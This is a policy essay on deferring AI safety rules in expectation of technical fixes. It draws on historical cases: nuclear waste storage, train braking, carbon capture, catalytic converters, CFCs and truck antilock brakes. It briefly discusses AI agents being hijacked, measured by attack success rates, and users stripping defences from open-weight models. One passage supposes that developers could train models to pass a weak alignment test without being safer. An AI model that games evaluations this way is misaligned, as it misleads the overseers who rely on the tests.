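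Outside evaluators can still depend on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission to see the data and to publish its findings, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. During the talks, Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A legislature could remove the need for permission by deferring the rules only if developers give independent forecasters access. The forecasters could then also see how much computing power each developer devotes to safety.

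## Three expected fixes that came late or not at all

Studies of past forecasts show how often predicted dates are wrong, but not what officials do once a date starts to slip, so this section looks at three older cases. US nuclear regulators licensed reactors because they expected a permanent repository for the waste. While waiting for automatic braking to become affordable, US railway regulators relied on drivers to stop trains. European lawmakers let companies build coal power stations because they expected equipment that would capture the carbon dioxide.

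### A repository for nuclear waste

After four to six years in a reactor, uranium fuel no longer produces energy efficiently, but its radiation could kill a person nearby within minutes. Experts agree that it should eventually go into a repository deep underground. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop licensing reactors until it determined whether safe disposal of the waste was possible. The Commission refused in 1977, but said that, as a matter of policy, it would not keep licensing reactors without "reasonable confidence" that the waste would be disposed of safely in due course.

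Two years later a federal appeals court asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whether there would be somewhere to put the fuel when two plants' licences expired in 2007 and 2009. In its *Waste Confidence Decision* (1984), the Commission found "reasonable assurance" that at least one repository would be open by 2007–2009, the period the court had asked about. This date seemed to leave about a decade to spare, because the Department of Energy had agreed to start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998.

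Some commissioners doubted the 2007–2009 date in separate opinions included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft decision of May 1983, *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste*. Victor Gilinsky wrote that nobody could count on a site by then, but that the fuel could safely stay at the reactors for an extended period. John Ahearne was confident that safe disposal was possible but could not tell when it would be available. The majority based its date on the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which Congress had passed a few months earlier. Ahearne pointed out that the Act had barely passed and that people often miss deadlines set by Congress.

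The Commission called its decision a prediction and promised to review it. At each revision it moved the date back or made it vaguer.

| Year | When the Commission expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
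| 2014 | No date in the rule | Analysed for three periods, including one in which no repository ever opens |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1989) called the second date "a more realistic timeframe" when proposing it, and meanwhile continued to license reactors. Because the Commission had settled the question for all plants at once, opponents could not reopen it when a particular plant applied for a licence. Plants enlarged their cooling pools and packed the fuel more tightly. The George W. Bush administration proposed a bill that would have required the Commission to assume there would be enough disposal capacity for new reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2007), but Congress did not pass it.

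The government did choose a site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state objected in 2002 and Congress overrode it. The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in June 2008 and tried to withdraw the application less than two years later, after President Obama's budget proposed ending the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) therefore assumed that the Yucca Mountain repository would not be built. Although that left no site, the commissioners still found reasonable assurance that a repository would be ready "when necessary".

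Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued, and in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) the D.C. Circuit threw out the finding. The judges objected that the Commission had never worked out what would happen if no repository opened. They wrote that it apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". An agency may ignore a bad outcome that is "remote and speculative", but reasonable assurance of success doesn't show that failure is that unlikely. The judges were sceptical that a repository was politically possible, but they didn't decide that question.

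In the worked example's terms, the Commission had estimated p, the chance that the fix arrives in time, but left out the consequences of the 1 − p case, in which it doesn't. That August it stopped issuing final licences that depended on the finding, although its staff continued to review applications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) replaced the finding with an analysis of the environmental effects of storage, including storage that never ends. Licensing resumed when the rule took effect that October. Dillon (2014), in *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*, reports that the Limerick plant was the first to benefit, with a 20-year extension. The D.C. Circuit (2016) later rejected challenges to the new rule.

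The United States still has no repository. Five states agreed in July 2026 to accept nuclear waste in exchange for federal help developing nuclear energy, according to KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). The Department of Energy has since chosen Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements, Patel reported on 3 December in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026).

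Finland's experience suggests that engineering was not the main obstacle. In October 2026 its government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel, 22 years after construction began on the site, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The head of Posiva, which built it, gave some of the credit to a stable society and predictable conditions. But the project was also slow, with more than 40 years of work behind it, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The ministry wanted the safety regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 and got it in August 2026. Posiva can't bury any fuel until the regulator has made a final inspection, and the company has given no starting date. The repository will hold 6,500 tonnes, while the United States may have 150,000 tonnes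 of spent fuel by 2050. A US repository would probably have taken decades even without the political fight.

American taxpayers are paying for the delay because the Department of Energy broke its contracts with power companies. The department's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) puts payments at $12.2 billion by September 2025 and the remaining liability at $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. Even that range assumes Congress will change the law to allow central interim storage and pay for it. In July 2009 the total paid was $565 million, and the department expected to owe just over $12 billion in total if it began taking fuel by 2020, according to congressional testimony by Cawley (2009). Since then the government has paid about $720 million a year. Some of this spending shifts costs from power companies to taxpayers, but the additional storage and security are real costs of the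 delay.

These figures don't show that the Commission should have stopped licensing reactors. Without those reactors, power companies would probably have burned more coal and gas, and air pollution would have killed more people. The fuel could also stay in pools and in concrete and steel casks, as Gilinsky had said, so the repository's delay was expensive but not catastrophic. The Commission therefore had better reasons for licensing reactors than the forecast it relied on. It would have been franker to assume that the repository might never open, estimate the cost of storing the fuel, and ask whether the reactors were still worth having.

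### Automatic braking for trains

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal, exceed a speed limit or enter track where people are working. On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration study whether to require automatic train control where passenger trains have to pass each other.

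In 1922, federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install some form of automatic train control on part of their lines. The expected fix was a version cheap enough to use almost everywhere. By the 1980s railroads were testing systems based on digital radio, which would need less equipment beside the track and might let them run more trains on the same track. The Railroad Administration supported trials, and in 2005 it issued standards for railroads that chose to install such a system, but it set no date by which they had to install one.

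In the meantime, railroads could run trains at up to 79 miles an hour on most lines with nothing to stop a train whose driver missed a signal. The Railroad Administration defended this by telling Congress in 1994, and again in 2004, that the safety benefits of a national system would not cover its cost. In the second report it accepted that the benefits might exceed the cost if more efficient operations were counted, but the railroads disputed that.

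The policy changed because of a crash on 12 September 2008, when a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal while its driver was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Just over a month later, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The cheap version had still not arrived when the Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2010. The agency estimated costs of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 20 to one.

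Most railroads missed the deadline. Locomotives had to work on other companies' tracks, so the companies had to agree on software and find radio frequencies. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted work on thousands of antenna poles while it decided how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. In the autumn of 2015 railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals in January rather than break the law. Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with extensions to 2020 for those that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020 the Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles that required it.

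By then the Safety Board had investigated more than 150 accidents since 1969 that positive train control could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people and injured more than 6,700. Some of these deaths came after the original deadline. Three people died in December 2017 when an Amtrak train took a curve too fast at DuPont, Washington. Two more died in February 2018 when another Amtrak train ran through a misaligned switch at Cayce, South Carolina. The signals there were out of service so that workers could install parts of the new system.

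The count comes to only about six deaths a year, which makes the long delay easier to defend than it looks from the total. On the Railroad Administration's lower cost estimate, the system costs roughly $80 million per death prevented, leaving aside injuries and damage. US transport officials at the time generally valued preventing a death at about $6 million. On those figures, the rule cost more than the harm it prevented. Spending the money on level crossings, where hundreds of Americans die every year, might have saved more people.

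A reasonable reply is that an average of past crashes gives little weight to a disaster that has not happened yet, and freight trains carry chlorine through large cities. In 2005 nine people died from chlorine gas after a train collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, a small town. But the officials who favoured waiting were counting on costs falling, and by their own figures the cost was still far above the benefit after three decades. They could have set a price at which they would require the system, and a date on which they would stop waiting for that price. Instead, Congress set the terms in the weeks after a crash, with a deadline most of the industry couldn't meet.

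### Carbon capture

Carbon capture and storage means separating carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and burying it. In July 2008 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, called for the launch of 20 large demonstration projects by 2010, so that broad deployment could begin by 2020. The following year the International Energy Agency (IEA) published a roadmap with 100 projects operating by 2020 and more than 3,000 by 2050.

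The expectation affected European law. In October 2008 the European Parliament's environment committee voted to limit large new power stations to 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour from 2015. A coal plant could have met that limit only by capturing some of its emissions. Negotiators dropped the limit two months later. The directive the European Union adopted in 2009 instead required operators of large new plants to assess whether they could add capture equipment later and, if so, to leave room for it.

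A coal plant on the Maasvlakte, in the port of Rotterdam, opened in 2016 with space for carbon capture equipment. Its owner and a partner had planned to capture about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year there, with European and Dutch subsidies, but they withdrew in 2017. The plant had still captured none by 2019, when the Dutch parliament banned the use of coal for electricity from 2030.

Whether the G8 met its target depends on what "launch" means. By 2010, according to the IEA, governments had committed to support between 19 and 43 projects, but many never opened. The Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, counted 26 commercial facilities in operation in 2020, about a quarter of the IEA's target. Several were gas-processing plants that had been separating carbon dioxide since long before 2008. Only two coal power stations had ever captured it on a commercial scale. One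 of them, Petra Nova in Texas, had been selling the gas to an oil field, and it shut down its capture unit in 2020 when the oil price fell. The unit did not restart until 2023.

Progress has been faster since. In October 2025 the institute counted 77 operating facilities, able to capture 64 million tonnes a year. That is still short of the 2020 target and less than 0.2% of the world's energy-related emissions.

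The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that the Department of Energy had spent $684 million on eight coal projects, of which only Petra Nova operated. The European Union had hoped for up to 12 demonstration plants by 2015 and got none. The larger harm than the lost public money is the carbon dioxide from plants that companies built without capture, much of which will stay in the air for centuries. Nobody can say how much of it a stricter law would have prevented. Some companies would have built gas plants instead, and most of the coal plants opened since 2008 are in China and India, where the European limit would not have applied.

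### How a promised technology can weaken present action

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that carbon capture is one episode in a longer pattern. They divide climate policy since the 1980s into five phases. Governments first talked of stabilising the climate, then of percentage cuts in emissions, concentrations in the atmosphere, a total carbon budget, and now temperature limits. Each phase came with promises that certain technologies would make the target achievable. These technologies ranged from nuclear power and energy efficiency to carbon capture and, more recently, machines and crops that would remove carbon dioxide from the air.

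Economic models connect the promises to policy. A modeller who assumes a technology will be available in 2040 can meet a target with smaller emissions cuts today. The model usually discounts future costs, so it tends to select the later option. Governments then treat the result as a plan, although nobody has committed to building the technology. When it fails to appear, emissions are higher and the original target is harder to reach, which creates demand for a new kind of target and a more ambitious promise. This can happen without politicians deceiving anyone, though McLaren and Markusson think the pattern has helped governments delay action.

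It is hard to tell whether the promise of carbon capture caused governments to delay cutting emissions. Governments that didn't want to cut them may have used whatever promise was available, and without carbon capture they might have found another excuse. McLaren and Markusson's history fits both explanations. Europe's rejected emissions limit is slightly more informative, since lawmakers replaced a specific rule with a duty to prepare for a specific technology, but many of the limit's opponents would have fought it over its cost anyway.

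Experiments on individuals have given mixed results. In Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), Germans who were told about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere paid for more emission cuts than those who weren't told. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air felt less threatened by climate change, which slightly weakened their support for cutting emissions. Neither result settles whether McLaren and Markusson are right, because their argument is about governments and the experts who advise them.

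Promises of future technology can also lead to stricter policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2014 that meeting a strict climate target without carbon capture would raise the cost by 138% in the typical model, and that in some models the target couldn't be met at all. A government that believed in carbon capture might therefore have accepted a target it would otherwise have rejected. Some promises have also been kept. Solar panels and batteries became cheap much faster than most forecasters expected, so a history of climate policy that concentrates on disappointments makes optimism seem less reasonable than it was.

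Better forecasts may change the minds of lawmakers who support a deferral because they sincerely believe a fix is coming, but those who would oppose the rule anyway will only look for another argument. One way to find out which lawmakers are which is to ask them, before the deferral begins, what they will vote for if the fix does not arrive.

### Why the three fixes were late

In all three cases the technology worked. Finland has built a nuclear waste repository, railroads were stopping trains automatically in the 1920s, and operators of a Norwegian gas field have been burying carbon dioxide since 1996. An expert asked in 1984 whether safe disposal was feasible, or in 2008 whether carbon capture was, could truthfully have said yes. Invention was the shortest of the three delays a fix faces, and deployment took most of the time.

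Deployment was slow for different reasons in each case. The repository needed a place that would accept it, and more research could not provide one while Nevada and successive administrations disagreed. Price delayed train control at first. After Congress made it mandatory, engineering and coordination between dozens of companies delayed it further. Carbon capture had some engineering failures, including a Mississippi power station whose owner gave up on its coal technology in 2017 after costs had more than doubled. But its main problem was that capturing carbon dioxide costs money and few governments made releasing it expensive. The price of a European emissions permit fell from over €25 a tonne in 2008 to under €5 in 2013, so a company would have lost money on every tonne it captured.

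A legislature should ask different questions about a promised fix depending on the obstacle. If the obstacle is political, it should ask who can block the fix and what they have been offered. If the obstacle is cost, it should ask who will pay for the fix when no rule requires it. If the obstacle is engineering, it can ask for a schedule and compare it with those of similar projects. Deferral itself contributed to carbon capture's problems, because the limit that lawmakers dropped would have given power companies a reason to buy the equipment. Without a rule, companies could likewise decline to adopt a defence against hijacked agents if it slows the agents down and customers don't demand it. Nobody has yet shown that a full defence is possible, an obstacle the three older fixes did not face.

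Officials in these cases were also slow to learn from missed dates. Take the earlier estimate of a 60% chance that a full defence against hijacking is possible, with a mean wait of three years if it is, which gave a 29% chance of getting it within two years. If six years pass without it, the chance that it is possible at all falls to

0.6e^(−2) / (0.6e^(−2) + 0.4) ≈ 17%

The chance of getting the fix in the next two years is then about 8%. A legislature that renews the deferral on the original estimate ignores six years of evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar when it moved its date from 2007–2009 to 2025 and then removed it. It called its assurance "reasonable" throughout.

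### The selection problem

These three cases can't show how often expected fixes fail, because they were chosen as examples of fixes that came late or not at all. Other cases, such as vehicle emissions, the ozone layer and truck brakes, would give a different impression.

The same problem affects the causes. Political opposition delayed the US repository, but many projects that finished on time may have faced it too. To know whether it predicts failure, a researcher would have to compare late fixes with ones that arrived on time. Finland is therefore a useful comparison, though it is only one country.

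To calculate a real failure rate, someone would have to list deferrals without knowing how they ended, for example every safety rule that one legislature postponed over 20 years because it expected a technical fix. Mullins came closer by checking every usable forecast in a set of old documents, but most of those forecasters were not asking anyone to postpone a rule, and people who want a postponement have more reason to be optimistic.

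## When a rule speeds up the fix and when it comes too early

If a rule gives developers a reason to look for a fix, deferring the rule lowers p, the chance that the fix arrives during the deferral. The calculation so far has treated p as the same whether or not the legislature acts. The carbon capture case suggests that p can depend on the rule, since European power companies had little reason to buy the equipment after lawmakers dropped the emissions limit. But a rule can also waste developers' time or commit them to a poor design.

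### How a rule changes the chance of a fix

A rule against easily hijacked agents would guarantee a market for a better defence, because every developer would have to buy or build one. Today a developer whose defence slows its agents down may lose customers to a less careful competitor, but under the rule that competitor couldn't sell its agents until they were harder to hijack.

These effects should be strongest under a technology-forcing rule, which requires more than existing technology can achieve, so that firms must develop something new. In *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the National Research Council uses a narrower definition, in which experiments must already have shown that the technology is feasible. The Council also reports that in the 1950s a Los Angeles County official wanted to require pollution controls on cars, but the county's lawyer advised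 that the requirement would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. Car makers therefore had little reason to start selling one.

A rule lowers p if it makes engineers spend time writing reports instead of working on the problem, or if it locks the industry into the wrong solution. Gans gives nuclear reactors as an example of lock-in. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but submarine builders chose light-water reactors, power companies followed them, and other designs fell behind. No safety rule caused this, but a law that required one particular filter on every agent could have a similar effect. A performance-based rule, which sets the result and lets firms choose the method, is less likely to cause lock-in.

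### What studies of regulation and innovation have found

Most of the evidence that rules encourage invention comes from pollution control. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. They found that regulation stimulated invention more than public research spending did, and that expecting regulation also helped. A deferred rule may therefore keep some of its effect if firms believe it is coming. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) studied patents in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* and found that both car makers and their suppliers innovated in response to US emission limits between 1970 and 1998.

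Other kinds of rule seem to have slowed innovation. In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, although critics replied that the decline had started earlier. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen estimate that these duties reduce innovation in France by about 5%.

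The pollution limits required a result that firms could reach only with better technology, while the French duties mostly add to the cost of growing. The hijacking bill would be more like a pollution limit if it set a maximum success rate for attacks, and more like the French duties if it mainly required documents. Patents are also better evidence of effort than of success, so a rise in patents doesn't show that p rose by the same proportion.

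### The two-period test when the rule affects p

Let p₁ be the chance that the fix arrives if the legislature acts now, and p₀ the chance if it defers. The two costs in the original test become

Cost of acting now = K + C + (1 − p₁)C

Cost of deferring = H + (1 − p₀)[(1 − L)(K + C) + L·D]

If the legislature can always impose the rule later (L = 0), deferral wins only when

p₀ > [H − (1 − p₁)C]/(K + C)

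With K = 10, C = 4, H = 6 and a 70% chance of the fix under the rule, the right-hand side is 4.8/14, or about 34%. If the chance of the fix is also 70% without the rule, deferring costs 10.2 and acting now costs 15.2. If waiting cuts that chance to 30%, deferring costs 15.8, so acting now is better even though no harm is irreversible.

Under the constant-rate formula, a 70% chance of a fix within a two-year deferral means an average wait of about 20 months, and a 34% chance means nearly five years. If speeding up the fix were the only reason to act, the rule would have to make it arrive almost three times as fast.

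A smaller effect is enough if the rule would otherwise stay in force longer, because an early fix then saves more years of running costs. Suppose a fix that misses the first period never comes, and the rule must run for five more periods. Waiting is then better only if p₀ is above about 55%, so the rule has to speed up the fix by only about half.

The same reasoning can count against the rule. With a 10% chance of being too late and a loss of 300 (still net of the rule's running costs), acting now was better when the fix was 70% likely both with and without the rule. Over the longer period, acting now stops being better if the rule lowers the chance of the fix below about 55%. A legislature therefore needs to know roughly how far its rule is likely to push developers toward or away from the fix.

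### The catalytic converter

In 1967 the US health secretary told Congress that pollution control for cars tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 then required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by a similar amount by 1976. Engineers had experimented with catalysts that clean the exhaust, but nobody knew in 1970 how car makers would meet the limits.

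Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology wasn't available. One senator called this a "realistic escape hatch". Congress also ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study whether meeting the limits was feasible.

Five companies applied in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and no car had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the limits applied. The agency adjusted the companies' data using its own assumptions and predicted that they would still meet the limits. For example, it assumed that emissions from Ford's cars would fall by about a fifth as the cars aged, whereas the Academy expected emissions to rise to 2.5 times their early level.

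George Allen, an EPA official, defended refusing a suspension because the agency could relax the limits later if the refusal proved wrong. Nobody could take back a wrongly granted suspension, since companies would have relied on it.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit disagreed. The judges thought relaxing the limits at the last minute would hurt the company that had done most to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead, but cars with the new controls were expected to perform worse, so it would be selling worse cars than competitors who had been let off. A year's delay, by contrast, would add little pollution because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Strict limits might even increase pollution if drivers kept their old cars to avoid the new ones. The court sent the decision back to the EPA and told it to show that its forecasting method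 was reliable.

EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the suspension that April. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces his reasons. He feared that if every company fitted catalysts to every model at once, a shortage of parts or a defect in assembly could disrupt the whole industry. So he set interim limits strict enough to require catalysts in California, which bought about a tenth of new cars. Elsewhere the limits were about half the 1974 limits, and he expected most models to meet them without catalysts.

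The technology spread faster than he expected. More than 80% of new American cars had catalysts in the 1975 model year. The change also depended on the oil industry, because lead in petrol ruins a catalyst. A separate regulation was meant to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

The full limits took much longer. According to the EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994), Congress postponed them in 1974 and again in 1977. New cars met the hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress also weakened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0, and the original figure didn't apply until the 1994 models (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards for Newly Manufactured Gasoline- and Diesel-Powered Light-Duty Vehicles*).

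Critics could fairly call this a failure to enforce the law. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement held up in court. But the interim limits for 1975 were already about 83% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car. Drivers get little personal benefit from cleaner exhaust, so companies probably wouldn't have fitted catalysts to most cars that soon without a rule.

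### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFC sprays in 1978, which was easy because pump-action sprays already existed. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder because it required a new chemical.

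DuPont (1986), the largest CFC producer, reported that its own research had identified alternatives by 1980 for some uses but not all. Manufacturers then largely stopped looking. Dugoua explains in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that governments would regulate. This is close to a direct observation of p₀, because companies with a promising line of research abandoned it when a rule seemed unlikely.

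In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Dugoua counted patents that mentioned any of 14 likely CFC substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The agreement increased patents on the substitutes by about 400%, or 135% under a more cautious method.

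Some historians argue that substitutes for CFCs were already available. In *There's money in the air*, Maxwell and Briscoe point out that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that regulation offered DuPont a better market for promising alternatives. Dugoua replies that if companies had been hiding finished inventions, patenting would have jumped as soon as governments signed, but it rose gradually.

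Both accounts are partly right. Chemists had known the most promising molecules for decades, and companies already produced two of them. They still had to learn whether the others were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that DuPont's leading candidate for refrigeration needed at least five more years of safety tests. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight rival producers had agreed to share the toxicity tests for another candidate, hoping to finish in five years instead of six or seven.

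Dugoua's estimates mean that patents rose to between 2.4 and 5 times their expected level. In the two-period example, the rule had to make the fix arrive almost three times as fast to be justified for that reason alone. If the Protocol sped up the substitutes in the same proportion as patents, its effect could have been just below that threshold or well above it. Governments also had another strong reason to act, because ozone loss causes skin cancer.

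The modest first target also mattered. It reflected what the industry thought it could achieve, and many of the early cuts were cheap because companies could recycle CFCs or use them more efficiently. As research lowered the expected cost of going further, governments agreed to a complete ban in amendments of 1990 and 1992. CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade. However, some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

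### Antilock brakes for trucks

Large trucks need much more distance to stop than cars, and they can jackknife if their wheels lock. In 1970 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring trucks to stop from 60 miles an hour within 217 feet, without leaving their lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. Manufacturers could meet this standard only with much stronger front brakes and an antilock system, a small computer on each axle that releases the brake when a wheel starts to lock.

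NHTSA considered this well within the state of the art, since some cars and aircraft already had antilock brakes. It repeatedly postponed the start date and lengthened the permitted stopping distance, which had reached 258 feet by the time the rule took effect for trucks in March 1975. But it refused a further delay, even though General Motors had warned that a driver could lose control completely if the antilock system failed. General Motors argued that the stronger front brakes would then make the new truck more dangerous than the old one.

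The antilock systems often failed. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit described spot checks of a small number of vehicles in which 48% to 65% of the systems didn't work. Radio interference made some brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected warning lights that wouldn't stop flashing, and the Greyhound bus company disconnected the antilock systems on new vehicles when it received them.

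NHTSA had little evidence of its own. Before the rule took effect, it tested reliability in only one early study, which left out the higher speeds, and afterwards it tested just three tractor-trailers. It also relied on manufacturers' assurances and on the absence of reports of crashes caused by the devices. The court accepted that trucks needed better brakes, but it struck down the 60-mile-an-hour stopping distances and suspended the antilock requirement until NHTSA showed that the systems were safe in use. NHTSA restored the requirement in 1995, effective for new tractor units from 1997.

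Nobody gave the court the total cost of the failure. At a hearing in 1975, Ford put its costs from the rule at $23 million, General Motors at $15 million and the parts maker Kelsey-Hayes at $25 million. Antilock systems added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of each truck. A White House council estimated that the whole rule could cost up to $400 million a year in capital. At that rate, the industry would have spent about $1.4 billion before the ruling took effect in October 1978. The amount wasted was probably lower, since some of the money bought better brakes that remained useful, and the companies had a reason to exaggerate.

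The lost time may have mattered more. Seventeen years passed between the ruling and the new requirement, and reliable antilock brakes might have prevented crashes in those years. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because the electronics had to improve.

### What the regulators knew

| | Car exhaust | CFCs | Truck brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the fix when the rule was made | Experimental catalysts | Likely substitutes known, two in production | Antilock brakes on some cars and aircraft |
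| What the rule measured | Emissions over 50,000 miles | Amount produced and used | Stopping distance and wheel lock on a test track |
| Main gap in knowledge | Durability and mass production | Toxicity, cost and redesign | Reliability in daily use |
| How regulators adjusted | Interim limits, then delays | Tighter targets in 1990 and 1992 | Several delays, then a refusal |

On paper, NHTSA's fix looked at least as advanced as the EPA's. The important differences were what the rules measured and how much the regulators learned before applying them everywhere. The EPA required a car to stay clean for 50,000 miles, so a catalyst that soon wore out would not comply, whereas a truck could pass NHTSA's braking test and have a broken antilock system a few months later.

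Outside scientists also checked the EPA's forecasts, and a court required the agency to justify them. The EPA planned to gain experience in California first, while NHTSA applied its rule to the national truck market at once. If the EPA had kept to its original date, catalysts might have failed in large numbers too, as Chrysler predicted. These are only three cases, chosen for their very different outcomes, so they suggest what to look for but can't show how often forcing works.

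### Whether the conditions hold for AI

In both successful cases, engineers had a plausible route to the fix, regulators could measure progress, a few large firms did most of the work, and governments could change the deadlines. AI regulators may lack these advantages.

In AI security, whether developers have a known way to comply depends on how strict the rule is. If a rule required every model to match the best one in the hijacking competition, the developer of the worst model would need a 17-fold improvement to reach a level that a competitor has already achieved. The full fix defined earlier would require even the best model to become about 500 times more resistant, which nobody has shown to be possible, even experimentally. A rule requiring that fix would therefore fall outside the National Research Council's definition of a technology-forcing rule. A legislature could start with the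 achievable limit and tighten it as defences improve, much as governments did with CFCs.

Attack success rates give the rule a measurable target, but attackers, unlike exhaust gas in a catalyst, adapt to get around a defence. A fixed set of attacks would soon have the same weakness as NHTSA's test track. The regulator would need to have new teams attack the agents that hospitals and banks use, and repeat the tests after major updates.

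Few companies train the most capable models, so those companies are relatively easy to regulate. But many businesses connect the models to email, payments and medical records, and their choices also affect security, much as the truck fleets' choices affected safety. An employee who is tired of approving an agent's every action may switch the approvals off, just as drivers disconnected their warning lights. Users of open-weight models can remove the developer's defences. A rule that applies only to developers would not cover these failures.

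Deadlines should be easier to adjust for AI than they were for cars. Car makers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model, while AI developers can often change their software in days. A regulator can therefore set deadlines at shorter intervals and correct a mistake sooner. It should still decide early whether to relax a limit. A developer that accepted slower agents to comply would lose customers if the regulator excused its competitors at the last minute, as the D.C. Circuit feared for Ford. Congress made such a late change when it gave railroads more time to install positive train control only weeks before their deadline.

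Alignment also involves few leading developers, but it has no agreed route and no target comparable to grams per mile, because it lacks quantifiable assurances, as Bengio and colleagues describe. If a law made sales depend on a weak test of alignment, developers would have a strong reason to train models that pass it, whether or not the models were safer. The legislature might then think the fix had arrived and lift the rule. In the model, that would raise the apparent value of p₁ without changing the real one.

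For now, a rule could more usefully force progress on measurement. It could require developers to give independent researchers access to their models and to publish the cases in which a model passed its tests and later misbehaved. Congress ordered the National Academy's studies under the Clean Air Amendments for a similar purpose, at least three years before car makers were due to start building the 1975 models.

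## How security fixes for AI have fared

Ordinary software is a closer comparison for AI than car exhausts or refrigerants. For decades, programmers have had good remedies for two of the most damaging kinds of software flaw, yet attackers still exploit both.

### Remedies that programmers were slow to use

The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a fixed command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately. Java programmers could write such queries by 1997, the year before Phrack, a hackers' magazine, described the attack, and more than a decade before attacks peaked. David C credits a decade of breaches and leaks with producing better defaults, and writes that the flaw is now rare in websites.

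SQL injection has lasted longer elsewhere. In 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. MITRE, a nonprofit that helps catalogue software flaws, ranked SQL injection second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. The ranking depends on how severe a flaw is and how often people report it in any kind of software, so it is compatible with David C's remark about websites.

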